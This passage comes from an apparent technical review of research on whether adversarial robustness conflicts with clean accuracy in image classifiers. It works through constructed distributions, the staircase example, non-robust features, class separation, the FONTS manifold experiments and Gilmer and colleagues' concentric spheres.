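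A better learning rate, rather than smoothing, may account for much of the gradient penalty's apparent benefit to accuracy on photographs. Mehrpanah and colleagues list the learning rate among the settings to tune for the penalty but not for the baseline. In the same comparison, a network whose activation functions they replaced with smoother ones after training had a sensitivity of 0.00 and an accuracy of 10 per cent, which is chance level. Their measure concerns only the direction of the gradient, so it does not show how steep the networks are or how well they resist adversarial examples.

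Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy under two attacks, both with an L∞ radius of 8/255. One attack searched for adversarial examples by querying the network up to 500 times, without using its gradients. The other used examples generated on ten other networks. They found that sharpness and input curvature changed together as they varied the learning rate.

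| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the query attack | Accuracy on transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 13% | 48% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 20% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 22% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 26% | 0% |

Zimmer and Karame conclude that smoother networks resist query attacks better but are more vulnerable to transferred examples. They say this is because the networks that produced the examples were also smooth, so their gradients were more like those of a smooth target. Robust accuracy requires the right label throughout the ball, so a mistake found by any attack counts. At a learning rate of 0.1, transferred examples inside the ball fooled the network on nearly every image, so its robust accuracy is close to zero, even though its accuracy under the query attack was 26 per cent. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the smoother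 networks were more robust in this sense.

Clean accuracy rose with the learning rate up to about 0.1, so among these normally trained networks, those with lower curvature tended to be more accurate. With a very small learning rate, however, training may end before the network reaches a good solution, which would lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to smoothness.

### Curvature in videos

*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among networks for the same dataset, those with higher test accuracy reduced curvature less. "Curvature" here means the angle between successive changes in a network's internal representation as it processes the frames of a video, so the result is not direct evidence against a link between a classifier's smoothness and generalization.

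A network can change this angle even if it has no input curvature. Suppose three frames are at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), so the path turns by 90 degrees. A linear function that multiplies the second coordinate by 0.1 reduces the turn to about 11 degrees, although the function's gradient is the same everywhere. The angle depends on how strongly the network responds to some directions compared with others.

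Harrington and colleagues also found that adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter representations than their normally trained counterparts. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, so it alone could produce the negative relationship between accuracy and straightening.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The comparisons conflict partly because they cover different ranges of smoothness. The normally trained CIFAR-10 networks of Yang and colleagues have Lipschitz constants of about 400, while the adversarially trained ones are below 35. Reducing unnecessary slope in a very steep network may help it generalize, but reducing the slope much further may remove responses that the network needs to tell the classes apart. Both associations could then be correct, since they describe different parts of the curve relating smoothness to test error.

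The training method confounds the comparison between these two groups. Adversarial training changes the inputs and the difficulty of the task as well as the slope, so the lower accuracy of the smoother group may not come from smoothness. Within a single method, the relationship is much weaker on CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues raised β in TRADES from 1 to 6, the Lipschitz constant fell from 28.0 to 13.1, but clean accuracy fell only from 85.0 to 84.5 per cent. On Restricted ImageNet, the same change reduced the constant from 2,145 to 201 and clean accuracy from 92.3 to 88.9 per cent, so strong smoothing can still reduce accuracy within one method.

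Comparisons across normally trained networks also have confounders. Width, label noise and learning rate affect both how well a network fits its data and how smooth it is. They can also change the scale of its logits, but dividing slopes by margins would remove the effect of scale.

The studies also measure slopes in different places. Khromov and Singh take the largest slope at any training point, while Novak and colleagues measure slopes at test images. Yang and colleagues find the largest ratio of output change to input change within a ball around each test image, then average these ratios. These measures can disagree, even for the same network. For example, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the loss gradient shrank on training images while it grew on test images.

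## Constructed distributions in which robustness costs accuracy, and the reply from class separation

Nobody knows exactly how the labels of real photographs depend on their pixels, so when smoothing a classifier lowers its clean accuracy, the cause could be the data, the training method or a shortage of examples. Some researchers therefore construct distributions whose labels follow a known rule. They can then prove whether an accurate and robust classifier exists, and how many examples a learner needs to find it.

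### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues define a problem with two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and d + 1 input features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95 per cent of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2 per cent of the time, because the standard deviation of the noise is 33 times the mean. But averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces that standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03y. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise moves it more than three standard deviations the wrong way, so it is right 99.87 per cent of the time.

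An attacker who may change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier falls to 0.13 per cent. The same attack can't flip the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1, so the classifier that uses only x₁ remains 95 per cent accurate.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

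δ·p/(1 − p)

in any L∞ ball of radius ε ≥ 2η. For p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a clean accuracy of 99 per cent limits robust accuracy to 19 per cent, and 96 per cent limits it to 76 per cent. At a clean accuracy of 95 per cent the limit is also 95 per cent, which the classifier based on x₁ reaches.

Counting inputs shows where the factor comes from. Among 10,000 inputs, x₁ agrees with the label about 9,500 times and disagrees about 500 times. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy makes about 100 mistakes. It is most robust if all 100 are among the 500 disagreeing inputs, so that it follows x₁ on a fifth of them. The attack makes the 9,500 agreeing inputs indistinguishable from inputs of the opposite class whose x₁ disagrees with their label. The classifier therefore follows x₁ on only a fifth of these too, and gets 1,900 of the 10,000 inputs right.

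The conflict between robustness and accuracy depends on the norm. The average has a slope of 1/10,000 in each weak feature, so the L1 norm of its gradient is 1, the same as for x₁. The two functions are therefore equally steep in L∞, and x₁ is more robust only because its margin is 1 instead of about 0.03. In L2, the gradient of the average has a length of 0.01, so the prediction typically changes at a distance of 3, compared with 1 for x₁. An L2 attack of length 1 reduces the accuracy of the averaging classifier only to 97.7 per cent, which is still above the clean accuracy of x₁.

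It also depends on the radius. If η were 0.1, an attack with ε = 0.06 would leave the average with a mean of 0.04y, four standard deviations from zero. The averaging classifier would then still be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because ε is smaller than 2η.

Better training can't remove the conflict within the range it covers. For slightly stronger weak features, with η ≥ 4/√d, and p at most 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine trained normally on the whole distribution has clean accuracy above 99 per cent and robust accuracy below 1 per cent. With adversarial training, its clean and robust accuracy both equal p.

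"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports a similar pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Normal training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Normal training on just the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust.

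Classifying photographs robustly may not require a loss of accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that people barely notice the perturbations used in practice, so they are already accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

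### Robust learning can need more examples

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a learner may have too few examples to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. The vector θ has L2 length √d, and the noise in each of the d coordinates has a standard deviation σ of at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

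In this problem a single labelled example x usually gives 99 per cent clean accuracy. The learner uses w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. For robustness, it averages yx over n examples. In an L∞ ball of radius ε, this gives 99 per cent robust accuracy with high probability if n is at least of order

ε²√d,

for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Below that range one example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every possible learning algorithm, at the largest noise level they allow and with θ drawn at random. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, expected robust accuracy is at most about 50 per cent, which a classifier that always gives the same label also achieves.

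This happens because noise in the weights largely cancels when the classifier scores a clean input, but adds up when an attacker exploits it. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. A classifier with weights from a single example has an average margin of about 10,000 on new inputs, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its clean accuracy is above 99.9 per cent. But the L1 norm of its weights is about 40,700, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the margin by about 10,200 and accuracy falls to roughly one half. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the same attack lowers the margin by only about 5,400 and robust accuracy rises above 99.9 per cent.

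A learner who knew θ would have almost perfect clean and robust accuracy here, so the difficulty comes entirely from the limited sample. Four examples are still very few, but the theorem describes how the number grows with d. For a fixed ε, a learner would need about a hundred times as many examples if d rose from 10,000 to 100 million. The theorem concerns the data needed for robust accuracy, and does not show that training for robustness lowers clean accuracy.

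A second distribution shows that the extra data are not always necessary. Each coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with a fixed pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But a classifier that first replaces every coordinate by its sign needs only one example for both, because no change smaller than 1 can alter a sign. Such a classifier is an extreme case of the ideal robust classifier that Hein and Andriushchenko describe, which is flat around the data and jumps sharply in between.

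MNIST resembles this second distribution because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added such a thresholding step to networks for MNIST, the networks needed much less data to become robust. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with less training data than robust accuracy did. This difference in the data may partly explain why strong smoothing reduces accuracy less on digits than on photographs.

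### The staircase

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which a shortage of examples makes robust training less accurate on clean inputs. The task is to predict a number from a single input x. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a few lie a small distance ε to either side of a whole number. The correct output is x rounded to the nearest whole number, plus noise. The rounding function, which looks like a staircase, is perfectly robust because moving x by ε never changes the correct output.

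The learner fits cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, and prefers the curve that bends least. Suppose its training inputs are 0 and 1, without noise. Normal training draws a straight line through the two points. Robust training also has to fit the inputs 0.1 to either side of them. For ε = 0.1, the least-bending curves give these predictions:

| Input | Correct output | Normal training | Robust training |
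|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.09 |

The robust curve has to stay level around the input 1, so it leaves that point almost horizontally and misses all the later steps. The straight line is slightly wrong at the perturbed inputs, but these are rare, so its average error is much lower. In the simulations of Raghunathan and colleagues, robust training also had the higher error on small samples. With enough examples from every step, it had the lower error, because it also predicted the rare inputs between the steps correctly.

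The training problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution, and the set of curves includes the correct staircase. This rules out poor optimization and limited capacity as causes of the loss of accuracy. If all the steps have the same height, the correct function is a flat line, and robust training helps at every sample size by averaging out noise in the labels. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy in this problem only when the robust function is more complicated than a function that fits most of the data.

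Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) prove that the same thing can happen in linear regression. Suppose the true weights of two features are (1, 0) and the training data contain no information about either, so the learner sets both weights to zero. It then receives one extra example with features (1, 1) and the correct output 1. The smallest weights that fit this example are (0.5, 0.5), which improves the first weight and worsens the second. The expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75 if the features have variances 1 and 10, but falls to 0.5 if both have variance 1. A correct extra example can therefore increase the error when the learner's bias toward small weights does not match how the inputs vary.

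Unlabelled inputs can repair this if a normally trained model labels them first, a method called robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. On the staircase, the straight line gives the right labels at the later whole numbers, and robust training levels the curve around each of them. With 1,000 extra inputs, this nearly eliminated the added error in the simulations. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than normal training, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

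Neural networks gain less. The table shows results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Normal self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

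The extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 to 4.6 points, if we compare methods that use the same images. For rotations and shifts, which are not small in any of the usual norms, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent, and self-training raised it further to 95.8 per cent.

Both papers report that on CIFAR-10 the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training shrinks as the training set grows. This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when data was scarce and hurt it when there was more. But in the 2019 experiments, adversarial training was also slightly better on one five-hundredth of the data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Min and colleagues that, for weak attacks on a simple distribution, the loss first grows and then shrinks with more data. The two groups may have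 observed different parts of such a curve. They disagree more directly on MNIST, where Raghunathan and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues say that Tsipras and colleagues found one because the starting weights had kept their adversarial training from converging.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues depends on weak features that help with clean inputs but that an attacker can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such features in real images. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels 1 and −1, a feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse this relationship with the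 allowed perturbations.

Ilyas et al. (2019) trained a normal network on CIFAR-10 and used it to build a new training set. For each image they chose another class, made a small perturbation that led the network to predict that class, and stored the perturbed image with the new label. Almost every image in the new set looks mislabeled to a person. They then trained a second network on this set alone and tested it on unmodified images with their true labels.

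In one version, every image of a given class, such as dog, received the label of the same other class. A network that learned from the visible content would be wrong about every clean image. Nakkiran (2019) reports in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the second network of Ilyas and colleagues, trained on this version with perturbations of L2 length only 0.5, classified 43.7 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

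The perturbations follow directions in which the first network is steep. The second network could use these directions to classify clean images, so natural images must also vary along them in a way that depends on class. A network forced to be flat along them loses this information, just as a robust classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' problem must give up the weak features. On this reading, part of a network's steepness helps it generalize.

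A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as the training image. A network trained normally on these new images had good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used a normally trained network to make the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

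### Steep directions that carry no information

The perturbations may also contain faint traces of ordinary features of the target class. A perturbation that turns a dog into a plane might make the image slightly bluer, because planes often appear against the sky. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that robust features can explain at least 23.5 points of the 88 per cent accuracy in the version with randomly chosen labels.

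Ilyas and colleagues answer that such traces would be too weak to matter in the version with fixed label changes, where the visible content is strongly associated with the wrong class. They report that their networks relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. Nakkiran's replication supports this only in part. After training with L2 perturbations, the second network gave clean images their true label 33.2 per cent of the time and the shifted label, which fits the visible content, 27.3 per cent. With L∞ perturbations, the figures were 23.7 per cent for the true label and 40.4 per cent for the shifted label. The network learned something about the true classes from the perturbations in both cases, but the visible content had more influence in the L∞ case.

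Nakkiran also found adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful. At each step, the attack changed an image to push one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the correct label. The table shows the results for perturbations within an L∞ ball of radius 8/255. Its last column shows how accurately a network trained on the examples with shifted labels classifies clean images.

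| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Clean accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The original network's output changes just as steeply along these directions, but other networks do not share them and they carry no information about clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and point out that training a network on examples that do not transfer does not teach it to classify clean images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a 2026 paper, makes the same distinction and reserves the term "adversarial bugs" for weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

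A network can even become steep by overfitting on data that have no vulnerable direction. Nakkiran generated images that were almost entirely black or white, with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10 per cent of them. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can separate the two kinds under any L∞ attack up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. But after it had been trained until it fitted even the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction for almost every test image. Smoothing this network would remove only the steepness required to fit the wrong labels.

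Nakkiran also objects that the definition of non-robust features applies to every distribution. For instance, in the earlier example where all data lie on the horizontal axis, x₂ is always zero, so x₁ + 9x₂ predicts the label as well as x₁ does. At (1, 0) and (−1, 0), however, an L∞ change of 0.2 can move this feature by 2 and reverse its sign. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although it is vulnerable mainly through x₂, which contains no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such combinations, but argue that a network trained on perturbations of this kind would not have classified clean images correctly.

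Networks are therefore sensitive to changes in some directions that help them generalize and in others that don't, and a penalty on the whole norm ball reduces both kinds of sensitivity. Zhao says it is an open question whether robust training can keep the useful non-robust features.

### Classes that lie far apart

Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on real images, because images from different classes are far enough apart. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Perturbations smaller than r therefore cannot turn two inputs from different classes into the same image.

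They measured the L∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image of another class. The last column of the table gives half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, divided by the usual attack radius. If this value is above 1, balls of that radius around training images of different classes do not overlap.

| Dataset | Attack radius | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Half the training distance ÷ attack radius |
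|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues left out three of SVHN's 73,257 training images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates and two other very noisy images. No classifier can get both of two identical images right if their labels differ, but so few cases barely lower the highest possible accuracy.

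They then prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists for every r-separated distribution. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i)/r,

and choose the class with the smallest value. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most as much, by the triangle inequality, so the local Lipschitz constant of every fᵢ is at most 1/r. At a point of class y, f_y is 0 and every other fᵢ is at least 2. After a perturbation shorter than r, f_y is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the label stays the same.

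For CIFAR-10, r is half of 0.212, or 0.106. An attack of size 0.031 can raise the value for the correct class from 0 to about 0.29 and lower the others to no less than about 1.71, so the correct class still has the lowest value by a wide margin. The function is smooth relative to its margins near the data, makes no mistakes on the distribution, and is robust up to r. Smoothness at this scale therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the classes are separated.

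Yang and colleagues use this to answer Tsipras and colleagues, whose distribution is not r-separated. Its Gaussian features can take any value in either class, and x₁ sometimes has the wrong sign, so the two classes overlap. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues also requires ε to be at least twice the mean of the weak features, while the attacks used on images are smaller than half the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the conflict between robustness and accuracy to current training methods rather than to the images.

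### Separated samples and separated distributions

The function in the proof uses the distance to every input that a class can produce, including those that are not in any dataset. A learner has only the training images, and if it measures the distance to those instead, the rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training image. The measured separation limits how close a test image can be to the wrong class, but not how far it can be from its own. If a test image is 0.22 away from the nearest training image of another class and 0.3 away from the nearest of its own, as might happen, the nearest-neighbour classifier gets it wrong even without an attack. The theorem therefore proves that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a given number of examples. Yang and colleagues built proof-of-concept networks that were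 accurate and robust on some of these datasets, but left open how to train such networks with existing methods.

The measurements are also weaker evidence about the distribution than they seem, because in high dimensions even overlapping classes produce examples that lie far apart in L∞. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03 as before. The L∞ distance between two examples is the largest of 10,000 noisy differences, so the probability that any two examples are less than 4 apart is below one in a billion. Half that distance is 33 times the attack radius of 0.06, compared with 3.4 times on CIFAR-10. The sample looks extremely well separated by this test, but by the theorem no classifier can have both 99 per cent clean accuracy and more than 19 per cent robust accuracy on new inputs.

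Yang and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They say that their theorem applies to whole distributions but their measurements cover only finite datasets, so the results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on new data. Inferring that would require assuming that the available images represent everything the classes can contain. Because the test images are separated, some function can classify them robustly, but a function that memorized them could do that too.

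### Norm balls that contain another class

So far, robustness has meant that the classifier's label stays constant throughout the ball, which is a mistake if the true label changes inside it. In 2018 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues called this failure excessive invariance, meaning that a network's output stays the same when the content of the image changes. They used an invertible network to produce images that looked like one class but had exactly the same logits as an image of another. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which the network's label changes but the true label does not.

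In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that reducing one of the two failures can increase the other. They made small changes to MNIST digits that led people to see a different digit, and networks trained to be robust in large norm balls often kept the original label. These networks were robust by the usual definition but wrong about the altered images. A function that is constant on a ball containing both the original and the altered image must mislabel at least one of them.

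The measurements by Yang and colleagues imply a limit on the radius at which a classifier can be both correct and robust on every MNIST training digit. Two training digits from different classes are 0.737 apart in L∞, so the image halfway between them is about 0.37 from each. That image lies inside the balls of radius 0.4 around both digits, and no classifier can give it both labels. Smaller balls may also contain images that people would label differently from the digit at the center, because such images need not be in the dataset. Yang and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, well below this limit.

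The attack in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues also changes the most likely label. Suppose an input with label 1 has x₁ = 1, and the attack moves the average of its weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features now favour −1 by a factor of about e¹⁸, while x₁ favours 1 by a factor of only 19. Among unmodified inputs with these values, −1 would be more than three million times as common as 1, so a classifier that keeps the label 1 under attack is robust but would almost always be wrong on those inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore separate such cases from perturbations that leave the correct output unchanged, like those on the staircase, where more data can remove the loss of accuracy.

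## Experiments on data whose manifold is known

A norm ball allows changes in every direction, but natural inputs vary in only a few. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 coordinates. If six numbers, such as position, size and rotation, describe how a printed letter can vary, then six independent directions stay on the data manifold and 778 leave it. Neither the training set nor the test set contains examples in those 778 directions, so a classifier's slope there does not affect its test error. Whether robustness and accuracy are related may therefore depend more on a perturbation's direction than on its size.

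In the earlier example with all data on a horizontal line in the plane, a steep slope across the line puts an adversarial example close to every data point but causes no test errors. Reducing that slope therefore improves only robustness. Now suppose the data lie evenly along this line between −1 and 1, and a classifier with no slope across the line is wrong between 0.50 and 0.52. Its test error is 1 per cent, and another 5 per cent of the data lie within 0.05 of a mistake. Removing this mistake requires changing the function along the line and improves test accuracy.

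### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset called FONTS for which the manifold is known exactly. It contains images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers control the transformation, and the image is a differentiable function of them, so an attack can follow gradients along the manifold.

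They also used handwritten characters (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of faces (CelebA), whose manifolds are unknown, and trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. In a VAE-GAN, an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. A third network is trained to distinguish the decoder's images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic images. The images the decoder can produce serve as an approximate manifold.

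To vary test error without changing the training method, Stutz and colleagues trained the classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each number. They used the results to argue for four claims:

1. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold.
2. Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.
3. Robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization.
4. Ordinary robustness is independent of generalization.

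### Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold

The ordinary attack was projected gradient descent in an L∞ ball of radius 0.3. For each adversarial example on FONTS, Stutz and colleagues adjusted the six transformation numbers to find the nearest image on the manifold. That image was almost always the original, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by the directions to its 50 nearest neighbours and found the same result.

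Their explanation is that a well-trained network has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an image. The gradient of a function that is constant along a surface is perpendicular to that surface, so an attack that follows the loss gradient leaves the manifold.

The measurement is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because a random perturbation would also point almost straight off the manifold. On average, only 6/784 of a random perturbation's squared length lies along six given directions, so its distance from the manifold is about 99.6 per cent of its length. With 50 directions the figure is still about 97 per cent. The experiment confirms that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but it does not show that the network is steeper in a typical direction off the manifold than in one along it.

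### Errors on the manifold

To find adversarial examples on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues searched over latent codes instead of pixels. If z is the code of an image with label y, the attack solves

maximize L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over all ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3,

where dec is the decoder and f the classifier. Each decoder produces only one class, which is meant to keep the true label unchanged. On FONTS, the attack produced shifted or rotated letters. On the other datasets it made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the pixels more.

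Every on-manifold adversarial example is an input that could have appeared in the test set and that the classifier misclassifies. As Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoder's images were less like the images the classifier actually misclassified.

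However, "essentially generalization" overstates the third claim, because robustness depends on a radius and test error does not. On the line with a mistake between 0.50 and 0.52, the test error is always 1 per cent. A search within 0.05 finds the mistake from 5 per cent of the data, and a search within 0.5 finds it from 49 per cent. In the experiments, robustness similarly depends on the attack. Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* plots results for EMNIST networks with test errors of a few per cent. An on-manifold attack with a fixed L2 limit of 0.3 succeeded at most about 3 per cent of the time, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalizes distance but does not cap it, succeeded on roughly half the images or more.

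### Ordinary robustness and test error

For the fourth claim, Stutz and colleagues compared test error with the success rate of the ordinary attack. With normal training, more data lowered the test error but hardly changed the success rate. They found the same pattern with several architectures and attacks.

This independence may partly be a ceiling effect. The attack succeeded on nearly 100 per cent of images for fully connected networks, whatever their test error, so the success rate could not show small differences in robustness. On CelebA, however, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbation needed, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion.

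The fourth claim is consistent with the accuracy losses that other researchers found with adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues changed the amount of data within one training method, whereas those losses appear when researchers switch from normal to adversarial training. They also saw higher test error after adversarial training on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST. In their abstract, they claim that robustness and generalization are "not necessarily contradicting goals", which is more cautious than calling them "independent".

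Stutz and colleagues found that accuracy and robustness were independent except under adversarial training, where more data improved both. On FONTS, adversarially trained networks needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to be as accurate as normally trained ones. They suggest that adversarially trained networks have to learn to ignore noise patterns off the manifold as well as learn the letters. The need for more data agrees with the staircase example of Raghunathan and colleagues, where a shortage of data alone made robust training less accurate. The ratio measured on printed letters may not hold for photographs.

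Even on FONTS, accuracy and robustness still conflicted when the amount of data was fixed. When Stutz and colleagues trained on both ordinary and on-manifold adversarial examples, test accuracy improved but robustness to ordinary adversarial examples fell.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a manifold with an exact formula. Half of the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A perfect solution subtracts 1.15 from the point's distance to the centre and classifies the point by the sign of the result. The difference has a slope of 1 as a function of the point's position, and every data point is 0.15 from the decision boundary.

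A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack using projected gradient descent still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The attack rescaled each point to its original length after every step, so that the point stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, though it could have missed some.

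A simpler network shows how errors this rare can be so close. Its output, up to scale, is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input, and a negative output means the inner sphere. It is correct everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited data, training found such a solution. With one million training points, most of the coefficients fell outside the range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 out of 500), although the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion.

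Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so that all 500 are outside the range. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group. The weighted sum is then about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so it almost never exceeds 1. But the sum reaches 1 at a point with five sixths of its squared length in the second group, and a typical point has such a point within a distance of about 0.36.

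Steepness does not explain these errors, because a network that makes no errors on the spheres can be almost as steep. At a typical point on the inner sphere, the slope of this function is about 1.7. If every α were 0.8, the network would classify both spheres perfectly and have the same margin at that point, with a slope of 1.6.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors must be close to most points unless they are extremely rare. For an error rate μ on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

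Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. The table gives this limit for n = 500.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 0.0001% | 0.21 |

The proof uses the fact that errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 0.045, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to its equator. A cap that contains 1 per cent of the sphere must extend down to a height of 0.10, which brings it close to almost all the other points. On the line, by contrast, a 1 per cent error was far from most of the data.

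The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier's slope. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and the distances were close to the limit wherever they could measure the error rate. A network at the limit would have to cut its error rate by a factor of about 6,000 to double its average distance from 0.10 to 0.20. On this dataset, robustness and accuracy on the manifold therefore improve together.

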